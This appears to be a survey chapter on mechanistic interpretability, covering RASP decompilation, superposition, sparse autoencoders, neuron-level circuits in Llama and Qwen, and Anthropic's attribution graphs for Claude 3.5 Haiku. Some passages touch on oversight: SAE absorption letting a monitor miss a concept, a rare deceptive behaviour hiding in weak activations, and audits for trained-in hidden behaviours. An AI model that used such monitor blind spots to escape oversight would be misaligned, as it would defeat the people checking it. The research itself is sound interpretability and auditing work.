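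In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small transformers that they had trained in the normal way. Their method needs no training set of programs. It rewrites the transformer as a program in a variant of RASP whose attention can take any value between 0 and 1. This program does the same as the model if the model's rescaling steps can be replaced with linear ones, but it is usually far too long to read. The researchers then remove every part they can do without and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "equal to". They count the result as a success if it gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

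Two models, one with a single layer and one with four, were trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The initial program had 56 lines for the single-layer model and 16,201,616 for the four-layer model. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one. A model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens yielded a program with the same two steps as an induction head.

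The method worked only on models that had learned a solution general enough to work on inputs longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Models generalised to the longer inputs on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the researchers could decompile models for all 8. Models also generalised on 14 formal languages, and the researchers could decompile models for 9 of them.

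### Whether compiled models are too artificial

The main objection to these checks is that compiled models are unlike learned ones. Most of their weights are zero, each variable has its own dimensions, and each model does only one task. RASP programs also produce definite outputs, whereas the components of a language model often make certain tokens only a little more or less likely. A method could do well on compiled models because of their simplicity and then fail on a learned one.

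Trained and compiled transformers may differ in their algorithms as well as their weights. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Tracr would turn a step with two categorical inputs into a lookup table, which here would have 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

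The trained network did neither. It treated the numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding numbers became adding rotations. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them through identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

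This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. With k = 1, an answer off by one still scores 0.998, so the network adds the scores for several values of k, which makes the correct answer stand out.

Few people would have written this program, so a library of human-written programs would probably not contain it. Lindner and colleagues cite the same study for its strong evidence. When Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with idealised versions of the steps they had proposed, its performance sometimes even improved. Researchers can thus firmly establish that a network uses an unexpected algorithm, but only after a long analysis of that one network.

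Other trained networks do learn solutions that a programmer might write. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task and also taught it the attention patterns of their RASP program. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention that resembled the program's. This shows only that a transformer can learn such a solution when it is also taught the attention patterns. Huang and colleagues' models received no such help, so their results are stronger evidence. But their sorting model does not use the method in Lindner and colleagues' program. It writes the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step looks for the smallest number larger than the last. RASP can express both methods, but someone who assumed that the model used the compiled program would have been wrong about its steps.

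Lindner and colleagues accept that results on compiled models may not carry over to real models, and they describe such tests as a minimum bar. Failing a test is more informative than passing it, which is only weak evidence that a method works on real models. If a method misses a circuit in a tiny model with one task, there is little reason to trust it in a model with thousands of tasks. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument for InterpBench.

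The argument holds only if the artificial model is easier in the ways that affect the method. ACDC's failure on compiled models depended on which replacement activations were used to define the correct circuit. Attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench, where the gradients were unusually small, yet it scored 0.73 on the known circuit in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, slightly above one version of EAP-IG. A failure on a known circuit is therefore a good reason to distrust a method until someone finds the cause, which is much easier to do when the circuit is known.

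## Choosing between neurons and learned features

Tracr gives every variable in a program its own dimensions, so researchers studying a compiled model know which numbers to look at. In a trained model, they have to choose their units before they can search for a circuit. MLP neurons are the obvious choice, but many respond to seemingly unrelated things. For several years, most researchers therefore trained second networks to extract cleaner units from the activations. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons had been easier to understand all along, and researchers now disagree about which unit to use.

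### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In an ideal image classifier, each neuron would respond to one property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies why real networks depart from this ideal. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that is only nearly perpendicular to the others. A space of *n* dimensions has room for at most *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones when *n* is large.

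To study this, they trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A network that used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, had two dimensions in which to store five features. It stored only the two most important features when all five were always present, but it stored all five when each was absent 90% of the time, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

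The geometry of the pentagon shows why rare features are easier to pack. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. A bias b of −0.31 cancels this, so only the feature that is present has a positive reading, 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, the absent feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. Each of the two present features reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative and becomes zero. The network therefore misses both present features and detects an absent one. Such errors do little harm only if the features rarely occur together.

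If the dimensions in question are neurons, each neuron will respond to several features, which makes it polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this distinction. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, a and b. One neuron's activation is 0.7a + 0.7b and the other's is 0.7a − 0.7b. Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are no more features than neurons, and a rotation separates the features perfectly. So a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is polysemantic, but superposition is only one possible explanation.

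### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer's activations are sums of many feature directions, and only a few features are active at a time, a second network might be able to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a network. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

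x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here g is a nonlinear function, traditionally the ReLU, and training sets the other W's and b's. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In its standard form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_j

The squared distance between x and x̂ penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises feature activity, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Researchers hold the columns of W_dec to a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the activity penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. They then examine the texts on which each feature is active and label it, much as they would a neuron.

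An SAE trained on an MLP's output can find features in that output, but it gives no account of how the MLP computed them. A transcoder does, because it learns to imitate the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input z, computes a sparse list f from it, and minimises

‖MLP(z) − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖² + λ · Σ f_j

Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. Researchers can therefore follow the computation from feature to feature, if the transcoder computes its output the same way the MLP does.

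Neither kind of network reproduces the original exactly. For an SAE, the activation is x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is whatever the features failed to capture. Researchers who drop ε study a damaged model, while keeping it as a node in the circuit leaves part of the explanation as a vector that nobody can interpret. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream usually lowered its next-word prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq extrapolated these figures from general scaling trends, and SAEs have changed since. The comparison still explains why a small rise in loss can be misleading, since a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

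The features also depend on how the SAE is trained. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. For example, it might have separate features for commas and full stops where a smaller SAE has one for punctuation. No size is obviously right, so the number of features an SAE finds is weak evidence of how many the model has.

Absorption is harder to notice, and it follows directly from the penalty on activity. Suppose a model represents "Texas" and "Dallas" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about Dallas activates both. An SAE with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. If its "Dallas" feature points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation perfectly with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The "Texas" feature then stays at zero for texts about Dallas.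 Its top examples would still all be about Texas, but someone who used it to monitor for mentions of Texas would miss the texts about Dallas.

A network that has learned nothing can also yield a readable set of features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making many comparisons. Running the same interpretability method on a random network is a useful check against such false findings, and neuron descriptions need it as much as SAE features do.

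SAEs and transcoders both represent a feature as a direction and treat the length along that direction as the feature's strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges this assumption using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one vector that steers the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If length measured only strength, a longer vector would produce more of the same behaviour. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have such effects, so they may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Even so, researchers can't assume that a direction from an SAE or a neuron keeps its meaning when they change its strength.

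Even if the learned features were perfect, some of the weights between them would be misleading. The connection between two features is the product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so many unrelated features have nonzero connections. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A diagram drawn from the weights alone would include these connections and suggest functions that the model doesn't have.

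### Training a network with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also try to train models whose individual neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons. Activations in the residual stream also became sparser as the researchers set more weights to zero.

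Researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that predicted text about equally well. For each of a set of simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller on average in the sparse model. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, because ablating only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model, severely damaged performance.

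A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. In an ordinary model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each. The researchers tested a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. Weights of zero need no explanation, and the researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones.

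The sparse models keep only some of the language ability of ordinary, dense ones. Because they are new models, their circuits may also differ from those an existing product uses for the same task. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with bridges, which are linear maps that convert between their activations. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could switch between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. Researchers can then change something in the sparse model and look for the corresponding effect in the dense one, though the bridges are approximations too.

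### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1

The case for SAEs rested partly on comparisons in which circuits made of SAE features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. These comparisons used the MLP's output, after the layer compresses its neurons back to the size of the residual stream, which Arora and colleagues suspected was the wrong thing to measure. Each neuron adds a vector spread over thousands of numbers in that output, so a change in one neuron's activation can look like thousands of small changes.

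They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, with a task in which the verb has to agree with its subject. The sentences came in four kinds:

| Beginning of the sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

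For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They scored every unit by its estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verbs, kept the highest-scoring units and mean-ablated the others. Then they measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this with neurons, the outputs of MLPs and attention heads, the residual stream, and published SAEs that have eight times as many features as the vectors they decompose have dimensions.

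Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. When the researchers scored units with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With the more accurate scores from RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers counted the same neuron at two word positions as two units. They also let the SAE circuits include error terms, which made the comparison fairer by accounting for what the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

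This result removes the main quantitative argument against neurons for this task, but agreement is one of the simplest things a language model does. The researchers ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads working normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they also needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

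The researchers also studied a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search in the chat version of the model returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" could alter the top answer.

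One neuron had a consistent effect over a set of 50 such questions. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases. This is good causal evidence for that neuron's role. The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker, because the researchers selected fewer than a tenth of the neurons, based on how well their descriptions fitted the proposed explanation.

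### The argument that networks are already clean

Cammarata made the strongest case for neurons in an October 2026 essay. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped produce.

*Zoom In* showed a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second circuit of the same kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, his new explanation of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is that it detects a V shape they share.

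Cammarata attributes much of the remaining disorder to old architecture. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. When he retrained the network with a modernized design, on the same data and at the same size, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger network has neurons for several types. If the networks used superposition, the smaller ones would be expected to have more unrelated concepts per neuron.

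For language models, he describes a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were an arbitrary mixture.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He does not yet understand another 2% to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The MLPs in such models compute each neuron's activation as

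SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

and the second factor can make the result strongly positive or strongly negative. Counting poles is reasonable if the two signs do different work, but it also means that a neuron with one job at each end counts as two clean poles, even if the jobs have nothing to do with each other.

These figures are far higher than earlier ones. When researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Newer models, better tools and a different standard for calling a neuron interpretable may each explain part of the difference. Cammarata says that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example,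 also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He advises against treating any single score as precise.

### Tests of sparsity and of written descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested the argument on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

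They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the earlier neurons that caused them and the later neurons that used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. Some were polysemantic by this standard, which differs from asking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. A neuron can serve the same function in texts that look unrelated.

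AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers ablated the neuron and put the predictions in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored, in passages where the neuron is strongly active.
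- **Synthesis.** Models used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most informative because a description passes only if it captures something the rest of the model uses. Random text makes the detection test easier than near misses would. For example, distinguishing a neuron that responds to Colorado from one that responds to the whole American West would take passages about Utah. The synthesis test can confirm that a description names something that excites the neuron, but the description could pass while leaving out half of what the neuron responds to.

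The results also mainly concern strong activations, which on their own gave a misleading picture of Goh and colleagues' East Africa neuron. Tigges and colleagues address this for their model, where they found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. But they measured the effect of removing the weaker activations as an average over text. If a rare behaviour, such as deceiving a user in one conversation in a million, depended entirely on weak activations, removing them would hardly change that average.

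testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which texts the results were based on. The post lists kinds of input the methods should be tested on, including nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar inputs like these, and a description that works on ordinary web text may fail on them.

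Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figure also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

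| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when one counts all of its neurons. Each layer has a shared expert that is always active, in addition to the experts that the router selects, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the selected experts. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already grouped similar tokens.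 inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

These results show that much work remains even after someone has described every neuron correctly, since an explanation of how a large model predicts a single word may involve hundreds of thousands of activations. They don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one function, which the study did not test.

Much of the disagreement about the essay seems to concern this gap between knowing the parts and understanding the whole. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work internally. Potts's criticism that the essay is little more than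 a hunch was stronger before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements in November. Hilton's criticism could still hold even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because a list of what each part responds to does not explain how the parts produce an answer together.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome because its business depends on customers believing that models can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Evidence from outside researchers is therefore especially useful.

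### What neurons write to the residual stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studies both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron's output raises the score of "John". An automatic description based only on when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

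The researchers translated the neurons' output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a model's internal vectors, and checked these interpretations by ablating neurons or moving neuron outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons at different depths. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

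The 1% figure does not directly confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can respond to two unrelated situations and still add only one concept, as the "John" neuron does. Such a neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but not if judged by its outputs. The output matters more for predicting what the model will do, but anyone using the neuron as an alarm also needs to know everything that might activate it.

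Superposition might also occur in only some parts of a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Compression is more necessary in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. She also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts yielded fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

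This argument concerns what training should favour, and Linsefors limits it to well-trained models close to full capacity. It would explain how neurons could be readable while the connections between them remain full of interference. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still started from the view that a neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context, so researchers at Anthropic do not all agree.

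Image models also provide evidence against choosing neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. If Cammarata is right that older designs made neurons harder to interpret, this result may not apply to current models. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for a language model like those Goodfire studied.

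### What each choice costs

Neurons are the easiest place to start because they are already part of the model. Studying them requires no second network and leaves no error term, so ablating one changes the model itself. Versions of a model are also easy to compare, because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the model it came from, while a sparse autoencoder trained on one version may fit the other badly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons before and after fine-tuning to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

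In the same study, neurons selected without any labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering a model with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons are therefore a good choice when labels are scarce or when the exact behaviour of the original model matters. The main drawback is that someone must then group and describe hundreds of neurons to explain one behaviour.

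SAEs and transcoders require that work at the start, because researchers have to train one for each part of the model they want to study and then check how much it leaves out. A single feature may then capture a concept that is spread over many neurons. Learned features are also more useful in the residual stream, which has no natural units of its own. An SAE is most helpful when researchers don't know in advance which concepts to look for, since methods trained on labelled examples often outperform it when they do. Because of absorption, a feature can stay inactive even when its concept is present, so a single SAE feature is a poor safeguard on its own. Arora and colleagues recommend first comparing any new method of this kind with plain MLP neurons, which studies of circuits have rarely done.

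Training a model with mostly zero weights suits questions about mechanism that researchers can answer by studying a small model, such as how a transformer tracks open brackets in code. It produces smaller circuits than the alternatives, and researchers can sometimes identify what each weight does, but they have to control the training and accept a weaker model. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use this method and will usually have to combine MLP neurons with learned directions in the residual stream.

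## Tracing single answers through a production model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how learned features combine to produce a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model, released in October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer.

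### Building an attribution graph

The researchers first replace the model's MLPs with something easier to read. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have the activations

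a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

and the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Because a feature can write to many layers, one feature can represent a concept that several layers reinforce, replacing a chain of near-copies. On a prompt about Copenhagen, for example, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

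The imitation is far from exact, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method on a smaller, 18-layer model. With all its MLPs replaced, that model predicted the same next token as the original half the time on a test that excluded easy tokens. For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model, which adds an error term at every layer equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. It also freezes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder works the way the MLPs do.

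Freezing these parts makes the remaining interactions linear. The contribution of an active feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much the input to t rises for each unit of a_s, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose two earlier features have activations of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and an error term adds 0.3. The input to t is then 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4, and t is active if this exceeds its threshold.

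Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. The researchers estimate each node's influence on the answer along all paths through the graph and remove the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then manually group features that have the same role. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, for instance, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the answer. None of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

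The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement to a model organism in biology, which is informative about another organism only as far as the two are alike. Once the labels and groups are settled, the last step is therefore to suppress or add features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Some agreement is automatic, because the procedure holds part of the network at chosen values and direct effects within that part have to match. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

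### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contained a two-step route, in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". It also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which could reflect a memorised answer to a similar sentence.

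When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

For a more specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although the researchers had to activate the features for those places more strongly.

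The swap is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step and then uses that representation to choose a capital, because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not produce "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later changed the answer to the same question in Llama 3.1 by weakening "Texas" neurons, so the finding does not depend on a transcoder. It is harder to tell how much of the original answer came from the two-step route rather than the shortcut, because the interventions push features well outside their usual range, and Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Such results can show that the features can control the answer, but they may exaggerate how much the features normally do so.

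### Planning a rhyme

In the poetry case, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word.

The researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green" from another poem, trying this at different tokens. It affected the last word only when they did it at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line fits its new ending but no longer rhymes. Suppressing "rabbit" in the original poem also changed the words leading up to the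 rhyme so that they suited "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder had missed them or because the model does not always plan.

Outside groups cannot repeat this experiment exactly because the model and its transcoder are proprietary. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a similar experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open cross-layer transcoders. Steering at the newline had a strong effect, but on the wrong word. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times, while the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

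The transcoders might have lacked the right features, so Jacopin also ran a test without them. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He then patched the whole residual stream at the newline from one poem into the other, at every layer. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, and the difference is not statistically significant. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, because Haiku is far larger than these models.

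Other results suggest that model size matters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line in Qwen3 models, which changed the rhyme in the versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from the newline and from the first word after it. In Gemma 3 models, the newline probe's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The probe result is correlational, but together the two studies make it plausible that larger models carry information about a rhyme forward from the end of the previous line. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the planned word also shapes the words before it, so the evidence for that part of the claim still comes mainly from Haiku.

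### A sum, and the model's account of it

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel calculations that combine to give 95. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for adding numbers near 36 and near 60, then a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

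Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the two calculations are separate. Suppressing a last-digit feature for either number weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the estimate of size mostly intact. After they suppressed the feature for the 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit is right, and the last digit is what adding 9 to 9 would give. But suppressing the feature for the 9 produced 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

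The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model was apparently adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. But the graph for this conversation contained the same parallel features as before. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in text, which need not give it any access to how it does the sums, so the mismatch is not evidence that it was trying to deceive.

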